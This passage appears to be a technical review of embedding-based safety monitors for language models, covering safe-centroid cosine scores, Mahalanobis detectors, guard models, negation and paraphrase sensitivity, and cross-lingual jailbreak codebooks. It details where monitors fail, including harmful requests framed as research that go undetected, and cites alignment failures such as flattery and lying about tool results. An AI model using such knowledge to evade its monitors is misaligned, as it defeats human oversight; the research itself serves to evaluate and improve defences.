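This is possible because the average of many unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and the more scattered they are, the more they cancel out and the shorter the average. If the safe and unsafe averages point in nearly the same direction, as they will when the replies share topics or the encoder is strongly anisotropic, the sign of Δ depends mostly on which group is more tightly clustered, which in the example is the unsafe replies.

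Kadadekar's proposition is that safe examples alone can't settle the sign. For any population of safe replies whose average has a length between 0 and 1, there is one possible population of unsafe replies that makes Δ positive and another that makes it negative. The proof constructs both:

1. Let a be the length of the safe average and e the unit vector in its direction.
2. Put a share (1 + b)/2 of the unsafe replies at e and the remaining (1 − b)/2 at the opposite point, −e, where b is a number between 0 and 1. Their average is b times e.
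3. The gap is then Δ = a − b. A value of b below a makes it positive, and a value above a makes it negative.

If a = 0.6 and 70 per cent of the unsafe replies are at e, then b = 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. If 90 per cent are at e, then b = 0.8 and the gap is −0.2. The safe replies are identical in both cases, so an operator couldn't work out which case applies from safe data alone, however much they collected. The proof only has to show that both signs are possible, so it can place replies at two opposite points even though real replies aren't distributed that way.

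An unsafe average removes the ambiguity. Instead of projecting a reply onto s, the monitor can project it onto the safe-minus-unsafe direction, s − u. The expected gap between safe and unsafe replies is then

s · (s − u) − u · (s − u) = ‖s − u‖²

which can't be negative. In the example, s − u is (−0.1, −0.2). Safe replies average −0.06 on this score and unsafe replies −0.11, so the safe ones now come out higher. This guarantees the order of the two averages only. The individual replies may still overlap so much that the AUC is poor.

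### Three sets of labelled replies

Kadadekar then tested the safe centroid on real replies from three collections. People labelled the replies in two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. From BeaverTails, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had received both safe and unsafe replies. PKU-SafeRLHF contains two replies to each prompt, and Kadadekar kept the pairs in which only one reply was safe. The third collection, Aegis 2.0, served as a secondary check because the replies used were labelled by a jury of language models and weren't matched by prompt.

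The four frozen encoders were all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (also used by the sleeper-agent detector), the larger all-mpnet-base-v2, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, Kadadekar averaged the final token vectors. All replies to a prompt went into the same part of the data, so no score was tested on a prompt used to fit it. The test sets contained 1,868 replies from BeaverTails, 3,486 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 948 from Aegis. The table shows the range of AUCs across the encoders.

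| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the reply | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe-minus-unsafe direction | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear classifier trained on the labels | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

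On the human-labelled data, distance from the safe centroid performed close to chance. Of the twelve combinations of data and encoder, seven differed reliably from chance after correction for multiple tests, and six of those were below it. Reply length did better than the centroid in every PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis combination, and the centroid's largest advantage over length on BeaverTails was 0.016. A classifier using only surface features, such as punctuation, capital letters and the share of lines in lists, did better than the centroid in every combination.

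When PKU-SafeRLHF pairs a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, similarity to the safe centroid ranked the safe reply higher 48.3 per cent of the time with MiniLM and only 40.9 per cent with mpnet. With MiniLM, the safe-minus-unsafe direction ranked the safe reply higher 73.1 per cent of the time, so the embeddings do contain information about safety that similarity to the safe centroid does not capture. Subtracting similarity to an unsafe centroid from similarity to the safe one, as some two-sided detectors do, gave nearly the same AUCs as the safe-minus-unsafe direction.

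On Aegis, the centroid's ranking was clearly inverted, with unsafe replies tending to be more similar to the safe average than safe replies were. The measurements match the formula. The cosine between the safe and unsafe averages was between 0.825 and 0.999 in all twelve combinations. The sign of the measured gap Δ matched the direction of the AUC in ten of them, and the gap was almost zero in the other two.

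The correct sign of the score differed between collections, so an operator would need labelled unsafe replies to know when to reverse it, and could use those replies to build a proper reference instead. Refusals don't explain the results. At most 5.1 per cent of the safe test replies opened with a standard refusal, and removing all such openings changed the AUCs for the centroid and the safe-minus-unsafe direction by at most 0.015.

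### How many safe replies get through?

Kadadekar also tested each score as a filter, setting a threshold on separate validation data so that at most 5 per cent of unsafe replies would pass, then counting the safe replies that passed in the test data. Letting through 5 per cent of replies at random would pass about 5 per cent of the safe ones, so a useful score has to let through a much larger share of them.

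The safe centroid accepted fewer safe replies than the safe-minus-unsafe direction on two of the three datasets. Depending on the encoder, the centroid accepted 3.9 to 6.1 per cent of safe replies on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.4 to 4.5 per cent on Aegis. The direction accepted 15.3 to 26.3 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 18.9 to 29.1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails the ranges overlapped, at 3.7 to 8.2 per cent for the centroid and 6.7 to 9.5 per cent for the direction.

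Even with the best of these results, a filter would block about seven in ten safe replies, too many for any ordinary chatbot. Adding a harmful reference corrects the direction of the score, but doesn't produce a working filter with general-purpose encoders. Kadadekar recommends the safe-minus-unsafe direction only as a diagnostic baseline.

### Replacing the unsafe labels

An operator without labelled unsafe replies may still have plenty of unlabelled ones. In theory, these could provide the missing direction. If a share p of an unlabelled collection is unsafe, and its safe and unsafe replies resemble those in the rest of the data, then the collection's average is (1 − p)s + pu. Subtracting this from the safe average gives

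s − [(1 − p)s + pu] = p(s − u)

This is the safe-minus-unsafe direction multiplied by p. When p is small, the signal is hard to detect because it shrinks with p, while the random and systematic differences between two samples of replies stay the same size.

Kadadekar tested this by subtracting the average of a separate collection of replies from the safe average. With the whole collection, of which 29 to 57 per cent was unsafe, the AUCs were 0.581 to 0.609 on BeaverTails, 0.623 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.563 to 0.710 on Aegis. When only 5 per cent was unsafe, no AUC exceeded 0.563 on any dataset, and several were below 0.5. The safe averages of the two samples differed by 0.6 to 1.4 times the distance between the safe and unsafe averages. At a 5 per cent share, the useful signal is only 0.05 times that distance, much smaller than the difference between the samples. The unsafe share of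 ordinary traffic may well be even lower.

Labelled unsafe replies were far more effective. The AUCs rose to 0.571–0.612 for BeaverTails with 105 of these replies, 0.625–0.693 for PKU-SafeRLHF with 634, and 0.720–0.791 for Aegis with 80. This was most of what the full set of labels achieved. The replies all came from prompts that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. Kadadekar chose these numbers to match the count of unsafe replies in the 5 per cent collections, so it is unclear whether fewer would be enough.

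### Scoring the prompt instead of the reply

Other evaluations can make distance scores look better because the prompt often reveals the label. A request for help with a crime gets more unsafe replies than a request for a recipe, so a detector can do well by recognising the kind of prompt. Kadadekar measured this effect by embedding the prompts without the replies and scoring them against a safe and an unsafe centroid.

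On the full datasets, these prompt-only scores reached AUCs of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though they ignored the replies being judged. On BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs it was exactly 0.500, because both replies in a pair share a prompt and so get the same score. Splitting the data by prompt isn't enough to prevent this problem, because it keeps the same prompt from appearing in both the training and test sets, but harmful prompts still have mostly unsafe replies.

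The prompt-only AUC on Aegis stayed between 0.621 and 0.649. The safe-minus-unsafe direction's high AUC there may therefore come partly from the mix of prompts, which is a reason to rely more on the two matched collections.

A score for a whole conversation has the same confound, because the embedding includes the user's requests as well as the assistant's replies. A monitor that uses this score may be good at finding conversations about dangerous subjects but still fail to distinguish those in which the assistant gave dangerous help from those in which it didn't.

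### How far the audit reaches

The findings held when Kadadekar fitted the scores on one collection and tested them on another. Across 24 such transfers, the safe-minus-unsafe direction had AUCs from 0.532 to 0.698. The safe centroid's AUCs ranged from 0.253 to 0.544, and whenever the test replies came from Aegis, it usually ranked unsafe replies as safer than safe ones. When fitted on Aegis, the safe-minus-unsafe direction was weak, with a best AUC of 0.579, so an unsafe reference from an unsuitable source adds little.

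The audit covers single replies in English, two sentence encoders from one family and two sizes of one language model. It doesn't test whole conversations or deliberate attacks on the monitor. Its confidence intervals don't account for how much the results could change if the scores were fitted on a different sample of training replies.

The matched design also removes clues that a monitor would have in practice. On a service with a narrow purpose, harmful replies may well be off topic, and distance from the service's normal replies could then detect them, as it detected "I hate you". The AUCs near 0.5 mean that the safe centroid barely separates safe from unsafe replies to the same prompts, but they don't predict how well it would work on a particular service's traffic.

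Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity with a single average. Other one-class methods, which learn only from safe examples, use more information about how safe texts are distributed.

### Measuring the spread as well as the centre

The best-known alternative is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text is from the safe average relative to how much safe texts normally vary in that direction:

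D(x) = √[ (x − s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − s) ]

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the safe embeddings. It describes how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose safe texts have a standard deviation of 0.3 along one dimension and 0.05 along another, and that the two are independent. A message 0.3 from the average along the first dimension has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.3/0.3 = 1. A message 0.2 from the average along the second has a distance of 0.2/0.05 = 4. The second message is closer to the average in a straight line, but safe texts almost never differ from the average by that much along the second dimension.

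Mahalanobis distance avoids one weakness of cosine distance from the safe centroid. A reply that lies further along the centroid's direction than safe replies usually do gets a better cosine score, but Mahalanobis distance counts the excess as a deviation. Still, no score based only on safe examples can guarantee that unsafe text will look unusual. If unsafe replies clustered close to the safe average, their Mahalanobis distances would be smaller than those of most safe replies.

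*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for learning only from safe text. It argues that ordinary requests occupy a concentrated region of embedding space and that attacks have to leave it. In one demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, straight-line distance from the safe average separated the two with an AUC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how the safe texts spread around that average, reached 0.944. For embeddings of length 1, straight-line distance gives the same ranking as cosine distance from the safe average, so accounting for the spread can improve considerably on cosine distance.

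Ganguly and colleagues' full detector, T3, describes each message by its position among its nearest neighbours in three encoders, then models how those descriptions vary for safe messages. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, it reached an AUC of 0.994. But the harmful test messages came from each benchmark and the harmless ones from the researchers' own mix of instructions and conversations, so a detector could score well by recognising where a message came from. On harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the two versions of T3 reached only 0.608 and 0.728. Inversion also occurs without cosine distance. A Gaussian mixture, a simpler one-class model that also allows for the spread of safe texts, scored 0.252 on these prompts, so it usually rated harmful prompts as more typical than harmless ones.

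A better-controlled test used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. After learning from 3,500 of the harmless prompts, the two versions of T3 had AUCs of 0.911 and 0.934. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of toxic prompts, they wrongly flagged 22 and 25 per cent of harmless ones. These results are good evidence that safe examples can be enough when they include difficult harmless cases, though the false positive rate is still high.

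T3 also performs best when it judges messages in batches. Two of its four neighbour measurements compare a message with the other messages in the test batch. In a separate test on several benchmarks, removing these two measurements raised the false positive rate at the same detection rate from at most 1.6 per cent to between 21 and 35 per cent. A monitor that judges messages one by one would be closer to the higher figures.

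Ganguly and colleagues found a limit similar to Kadadekar's using HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies in which people chose the better one. They treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and no method they tried did much better than chance. They attribute this to the data, because the chosen replies also contain toxic material and are extremely similar to the rejected ones, with cosine similarities above 0.95. A rejected reply also isn't necessarily harmful, so the result is weaker evidence about safety than the result from Kadadekar's pairs. But nearly all the methods did extremely well when the safe set consisted of mathematics problems and the outliers were about subjects such as cooking.

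### Unfamiliar but harmless

One-class methods, like safe-only references, tend to flag unfamiliar but harmless messages. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how a standard test can hide this problem. Using the inner states of a model that handles text and images, a Mahalanobis detector fitted to 414 harmless examples reached an AUC of 0.994 against three sets of attacks. The harmless test examples came from the same benchmark as the 414, so almost none of them were unfamiliar. As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmful group from the distance to the nearest harmless one. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also uses Mahalanobis distance, measured across several layers of a model. Kadadekar groups it with the methods that have both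 safe and unsafe references.

Distance from safe examples can also be added to the score of a detector trained on both safe and unsafe examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with a guard model, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. They deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the results of software tools. They then summed the guard model's score and each conversation's weighted Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations. With thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, this raised the average share of failures caught from 38.8 to 44.8 per cent.

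Detection of jailbreaks improved the most, from 46.3 to 64.7 per cent. Insecure code was almost undetectable either way, at 0 and 1.8 per cent. The improvement also depended on which model's inner states were used to measure the distance. Feng and colleagues used those of the guard model, which had been trained on unsafe examples. When they used the original language model's states instead, the combined system caught between 39.3 and 40.0 per cent, barely more than the guard model alone. The guard model's training on unsafe examples therefore contributed to the result, even though the distance itself used only safe conversations.

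Combining the distance measure with the guard model caused false alarms on safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the combination flagged 98.4 per cent. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the safe set reduced this to 7.6 per cent without lowering the average share of failures caught. An operator can therefore correct this kind of false alarm by adding a few examples, but only after noticing it and checking that the unfamiliar conversations are harmless.

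## Can the distance tell harmful from harmless talk on the same topic?

Kadadekar's audit compared safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts. A monitor that reads the user's messages has a similar problem, because people ask about the same topic for very different reasons. It helps to separate a message's topic from its stated request and from its intent, which is what the person means to do with the answer.

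A message's topic and wording don't always show whether it is harmful. "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent verb but asks how to stop a computer program. "How do I stop my neighbour reading my post?" and "How do I read my neighbour's post without him noticing?" share a topic and many of their words, but only the second asks how to invade someone's privacy. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a sedative is dangerous, and only their intent would differ.

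A small calculation shows how topic can swamp the rest. Suppose an encoder had just three coordinates, one for medicines, one for purpose (positive if harmful, negative if harmless) and one for locks:

- A harmful exemplar about medicines is at (0.96, 0.28, 0).
- A harmless question about medicines is at (0.96, −0.28, 0).
- A harmful request about locks is at (0, 0.28, 0.96).

The harmless question has a cosine similarity of 0.9216 − 0.0784 = 0.84 to the exemplar, and the harmful request about locks has a similarity of 0.08. A monitor that flags messages close to the exemplar would therefore flag the harmless question rather than the harmful request. The second coordinate separates harmful from harmless perfectly, but it contributes too little to the sum to change which message scores higher.

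Adding a harmless exemplar about medicines would fix this example. In practice, a two-sided reference would need both harmful and harmless exemplars on every sensitive topic, and differences in purpose would have to change the embedding more than ordinary differences in phrasing do.

### Negation and attitude

Negation is the easiest case to test because one word can reverse a request without changing the topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated nearly equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the first sentence at least as close to its negation as to its paraphrase 23 per cent of the time on average. For one pair, about polar bears and obesity research, BGE-small, the encoder HoloAegis uses, gave the paraphrase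 a similarity of 0.89 and the negation 0.95.

Cao also used a harder test, in which the encoder has to pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations with antonyms. Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The eight encoders averaged 59 per cent, but all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders in Kadadekar's audit, scored 31 per cent.

Negation can affect similarity even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long example about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

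Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed drift guard that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The guard raises an alarm when the cosine distance between them exceeds 0.4. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that preserved it. One rewrite turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, at a similarity of 0.9608. A stricter threshold would have helped little, because no threshold brought the average of the guard's accuracy on the two kinds of rewrite above 58 per cent.

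Frias attributes the problem to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's texts, about 72 per cent of the distinct words in an instruction and its reversal appeared in both, compared with about 6 per cent for an instruction and its full restatement. An encoder that responds to shared words will therefore place the reversal closer to the original than it places the restatement.

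Encoders can still be sensitive to negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations separated them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, while the configuration in the deployed guard stayed near chance. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten pairs and one model generated the texts. Replacing the guard's encoder with one of the two strongest did not raise the guard above chance on the original rewrites, where similarity in wording still conflicted with similarity in meaning.

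Other evidence suggests that embeddings contain information about negation that cosine distance doesn't capture. Cao learned a new weight for each coordinate from 200 examples, without retraining the encoders, and average accuracy on the three-way test rose from 59 to 74 per cent. In encoders that match text with images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the embeddings of different concepts in similar directions, but that the similarity score did not reflect this pattern. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the encoder on sets of contrasting sentences written by a language model. These remedies all need examples of the distinction the designer wants to keep.

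Attitude and purpose are harder to test because often no single word expresses them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that encoders capture them poorly because they are trained mostly to match topics and literal paraphrases. In a pilot study, they tested encoders on seven datasets about implied meaning, speakers' attitudes and social bias. A baseline that only registers which word pieces occur in a text averaged 62.2 per cent accuracy, against 64.8 for Sentence-BERT and 69.8 for the best conventional encoder. Encoders built from large language models scored up to 75.2.

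The larger encoders therefore capture more, but the improvement was uneven. On hate speech that avoids openly hateful language, the word-piece baseline scored 59.6 per cent and the best encoder scored 67.1. None of the seven datasets covers what a user intends to do with an answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

### Blunt requests and innocent lookalikes

Li and colleagues tested HoloAegis directly on harmful requests. They ran it and two guard models, WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (2 billion), on the same test messages. One of the three benchmarks, XSTest, checks whether a system wrongly treats safe prompts as dangerous because they resemble unsafe ones. It contains prompts like the question about the Python process. The table gives the AUCs.

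| Benchmark | HoloAegis | WildGuard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, toxicity | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.862 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.340 |
| XSTest, safe and unsafe lookalikes | 0.625 | 0.982 | 0.798 |

HoloAegis did very well on HarmBench but only somewhat better than chance on XSTest, where the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.546 to 0.704. WildGuard scored 0.982 on XSTest, so a model can learn to tell most of the safe prompts from the unsafe ones using their text. HoloAegis's distances capture little of that distinction. We can't tell from this comparison whether BGE-small's embeddings lack the information or the distance calculation fails to use it, because WildGuard works from the full text instead of those embeddings.

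The poor XSTest result is more telling because Li and colleagues had built the anchors from the benchmark's own labelled prompts, so HoloAegis already had examples of safe and unsafe lookalikes. Adding anchors lowered the AUC on XSTest from 0.731 with 30 per class to 0.630 with 100 and 0.625 with both 200 and 300. The last two values are probably identical because the benchmark has too few prompts to fill that many anchors. A plausible explanation for the fall is that a large set of anchors preserves individual prompts, so the nearest neighbour of a safe prompt is often the unsafe prompt that resembles it. With 30 anchors, each one averages several prompts and the ten nearest cover a third of the set, so any single lookalike affects the score less. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the comparison used only 225 test prompts.

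Li and colleagues attribute the HarmBench result to clustering, because the benchmark's harmful requests are direct commands that lie close together in embedding space. The detector needed only 30 anchors to reach an AUC of 0.990, which fits this explanation. But a detector can do well on such a set by recognising blunt phrasing and a few familiar subjects, without distinguishing a harmful purpose from a harmless one. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues don't state where the harmless messages in their test came from. If those came from another source, the detector could also have separated the two groups by style.

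The guard models had no comparable preparation on HarmBench's data. ShieldGemma's written policies don't cover some of the harms in the benchmark, such as copyright violations and phishing. Its AUC of 0.340 means it usually gave harmful requests lower scores than harmless ones, so it is a weak baseline here. HoloAegis's lead on HarmBench is therefore evidence that distance can find requests like those in its reference set. XSTest is the better test of whether distance can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

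### When the topic gives the answer away

The results on BeaverTails, broken down by type of harm, show a similar pattern. People labelled the replies in this dataset, so Li and colleagues tried scoring both the prompts and the replies:

| Type of harm | AUC, scoring prompts | AUC, scoring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Violence and harm | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.885 | 0.890 |
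| Illegal acts | 0.798 | 0.834 |

Sexual content is almost a topic in itself, with a distinctive vocabulary, so recognising the topic is most of what an encoder needs to do to detect it. The illegal acts category includes financial crime, drugs and weapons, and privacy violations. People also ask about tax, medicines and data protection for lawful reasons, so the topic alone isn't enough to identify harmful requests.

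Li and colleagues' explanation, the similarity of the texts within each category, predicts the same order. To separate the two explanations, a test would need a category whose harmful texts closely resemble both each other and harmless texts. Scoring the assistant's replies helped most with illegal acts, which suggests that some of the evidence of harm in this category is only in the replies.

### A claim that embeddings capture intent

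Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Their system embeds each prompt with BGE-small and passes the embedding to a classifier trained on 26,000 labelled prompts. With logistic regression, the simplest of the seven classifiers they tried, it caught 94.7 per cent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless ones. The harmless prompts included questions about medicine, law and historical violence. Ahmed and colleagues infer from the low false-alarm rate that the embeddings capture intent and not just keywords.

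A trained classifier does more than measure distance. In the three-coordinate example, it could learn to ignore the coordinates for medicines and locks and use only the one for purpose. In Kadadekar's audit, a linear classifier also did better on real replies than any of the distance-based scores. So even if Reflex-Guard did detect intent, that wouldn't show that cosine distance does.

The classifier may also have relied on differences other than harm. All the harmless test prompts came from one source, AlpacaEval, and all the harmful ones came from other sources. Of the 2,568 harmful prompts, 968 were human-written jailbreaks, often in the form of elaborate role-play, and 800 were in Bengali. A classifier could separate many of these from ordinary English questions by their language or format. Ahmed and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate for the sensitive but legitimate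 questions, which would be the most relevant figure.

One of the seven classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, works much like a distance score, because it labels a prompt according to the five most similar training prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.984 for logistic regression and 0.990 for the best classifier. So on this data, distance did nearly as well as training, but the design barely required either method to separate harmful from harmless prompts on the same topic.

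The most informative test used 60 prompts that presented a harmful request as something harmless, such as research or education. At the default threshold of 0.25, the best classifier detected none of them. Their average score was 0.05, much closer to the scores of harmless prompts than to those of other attacks. This suggests that the embeddings do not reliably capture intent.

Ahmed and colleagues respond that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 attacks without flagging any harmless prompt, but their figures can't all come from the same run. They report that most of these attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below 0.03. They also report that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, yet about one in 20 of the prompts that the same classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.25 was harmless. The claim that a lower threshold solves the problem therefore needs an independent test.

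### Training a classifier to state the intent

Guard models can learn about intent from labels that describe it. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) chose 1,275 prompts for which a group of classifiers had given uncertain results. Annotators wrote a sentence describing each user's aim and judged whether the prompt was harmful. Ferrao and colleagues then trained language models to write down the user's intent before classifying the prompt.

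Ferrao and colleagues' clearest comparison is between two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Both versions had to state an intent. One earned its reward for the correct format and verdict alone, while the other also had to describe the intent at a suitable length and in a way that agreed with the annotator's description, as judged by another language model. The comparison uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

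Rewarding an accurate intent raised the average F1 over five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836, though scores fell on two of them. The two largest gains were on ToxicChat, from 0.685 to 0.743, and on XSTest's safe and unsafe lookalikes, from 0.904 to 0.958. WildGuard scored 0.945 on XSTest in the same comparison. HoloAegis's distances did worst on these lookalikes, so the reward helped considerably where distance was weakest.

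Ferrao and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. Including an intent in that reasoning improved the result in nine of twelve pairs of larger and smaller models.

In a few cases, a model trained simply to imitate the annotators correctly described a prompt's harmless aim but still called the prompt harmful, apparently because it contained alarming words. The model with the extra reward described nearly the same aim and classified the prompt correctly. About 30 per cent of the first model's errors persisted under all three improved training methods that Ferrao and colleagues examined. Many of these errors involved requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

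These results concern language models that process single prompts and write out an interpretation. They don't show that a frozen encoder would benefit, since its embeddings stay the same no matter which labels the designer collects. A designer could use labels of intent to train the encoder, or a classifier on top of it, but the result would no longer be a general-purpose measure of distance.

### Intent that the text doesn't contain

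Ferrao and colleagues' annotators inferred each intent from the prompt alone, so their labels describe the purpose that the words suggest. When several annotators labelled the same prompt, they agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The prompts were deliberately difficult, so annotators may agree more on ordinary messages.

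No detector that relies only on text can identify an intent that the text doesn't show. If the nurse and the poisoner send the same message and nothing else, an encoder gives both the same embedding, and a guard model has no basis for classifying them differently. Over many such pairs, the AUC would be 0.5 regardless of the model's size or the quality of its training.

If the poisoner said earlier in the conversation that he wanted revenge on the relative whose medicines he is now asking about, the text does show his intent, and a model that follows the whole conversation can connect the two messages. A monitor that embeds only the question about the dose will miss the connection. If it embeds both messages together, the embedding may mostly reflect medicines and family conflict, which an exhausted carer might also raise.

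A stated purpose is weaker evidence, because the poisoner can also write "I am a nurse". If one in 10,000 people who ask the question means harm, refusing everyone turns away 9,999 people who don't, but answering everyone also helps the one who does. The operator has to weigh how much harm the answer could do and how easily people could find the same information elsewhere. To treat the nurse and the poisoner differently, the operator would need information from outside the conversation, such as a verified professional account.

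## Does the score hold when a request is reworded or translated?

A person can make the same request bluntly or politely, in English or in Arabic. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) says that comparing prompts with a database of known attacks should recognise paraphrases and work across languages, which it lists as a strength of the method.

A monitor's score needs to stay nearly the same when a request is reworded without changing its intent (stability), and to change clearly when a small edit alters the intent (sensitivity). A score can easily have one of these properties without the other.

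### Stability and sensitivity

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) turns the two requirements into quantities that an engineer can compute for a single text x with embedding E(x). The engineer lists some edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and some that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. Then

R²_inv(x) = the largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the edits that preserve the meaning

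R²_sig(x) = the smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over the edits that change it

and the gap is R²_sig(x) − R²_inv(x). A positive gap means that every harmless edit on the list moves the embedding less than every significant one.

For unit-length embeddings, squared distance is twice the cosine distance. Suppose two paraphrases of a request are at cosine distances of 0.04 and 0.15 from it, and two edits that change its meaning are at 0.05 and 0.10. The farthest paraphrase gives an R²_inv of 0.30 and the nearest meaning-changing edit gives an R²_sig of 0.10. The gap is −0.20, so the encoder fails on this request. An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would have an R²_inv of zero, but it would be useless because R²_sig would also be zero.

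The gap describes only the edits on the list, and it measures how far the embedding moves, which is not the same as how far a monitor's score moves. The two are related, though. If a paraphrase x′ is at cosine distance d from the original x, its similarity to a unit-length exemplar r can differ from the original's by at most

|E(x′) · r − E(x) · r| ≤ ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ = √(2d)

If the cosine distance between a request and its paraphrase is d = 0.02, their similarities to the exemplar could differ by up to 0.20. Most paraphrases will change the similarity by less, because the change reaches this limit only when the embedding moves directly towards or away from the exemplar. Still, a paraphrase very close to the original by cosine distance can fall on the other side of a threshold.

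Contrastive training on pairs of paraphrases makes the score more stable when a request is reworded, because the encoder learns to ignore differences in wording. But most of the other sentences in a batch are about something else, so the encoder can reject them by topic and rarely has to separate a request from a near copy with a different intent. It may then also learn to ignore small differences that matter, as the results on negation suggest.

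Testing sensitivity requires near copies of a sentence. *Sentence Smith* (2025) produces them by converting the sentence into a graph of its meaning, changing one part of the graph and generating a new sentence from the result. The method works in only one language, and some of the sentences it generates aren't fluent.

### What paraphrasing does to encoders

*PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) tested how paraphrasing affects the agreement between cosine rankings and human similarity ratings. The test covered five encoders and nine English datasets of rated text pairs, with a language model paraphrasing the texts six times. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the average correlation with the human ratings fell by 1.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the encoder. For all-mpnet-base-v2, it fell from 80.4 to 75.4.

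Larger encoders were no more stable. In one family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points and the version with 8 billion lost 5.0. Results also varied by dataset, from a loss of 10.5 points on one to a slight gain on the only dataset of long texts. The paraphrases may have caused some of the loss. A language model rated their similarity to the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average, so some probably changed the meaning a little.

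A drop of a few points suggests that encoders handle ordinary rewording fairly well. They did much worse in *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), which tested stability and sensitivity together. The test used academic papers, legislation and news articles, with some edits that preserved the meaning and others that changed it. An encoder passed on a document only if it ranked the version with the same meaning as most similar to the original, a summary second and the version with a changed meaning last. The best of five commercial encoders passed 31.9 per cent of the time and the worst 1.1 per cent, while a simple count of character edits passed 33.3 per cent.

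The test is very strict because an encoder can fail by rating the negated document above the summary, even if it rates both below the harmless edit. A summary replaces or removes most of a document's words, while a negation may change only a few. The results therefore don't show how often the encoders fail to distinguish harmless edits from significant ones, but they do show that a long text can score as very similar to its original after its meaning has changed.

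### An English codebook for other languages

Translation is a demanding test of stability because it changes nearly every word. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built a bank of harmful English prompts and tested whether it could be used to detect attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept only prompts that at least one of two guard models also classified as unsafe. They call the remaining 13,811 prompts a codebook.

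The detector applies the same rule as WSO2's list of denied phrases, but with a frozen multilingual encoder. Alanova and colleagues made the test prompts by translating English prompts with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model, and didn't correct the translations. They took 1,000 prompts from each of three large benchmarks and all 200 from JailbreakBench. The table gives the results for BGE-M3, their main encoder. The last two columns show the share of harmful prompts the detector caught with the false positive rate limited to about 1 per cent.

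| Benchmark | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection set used for the codebook | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
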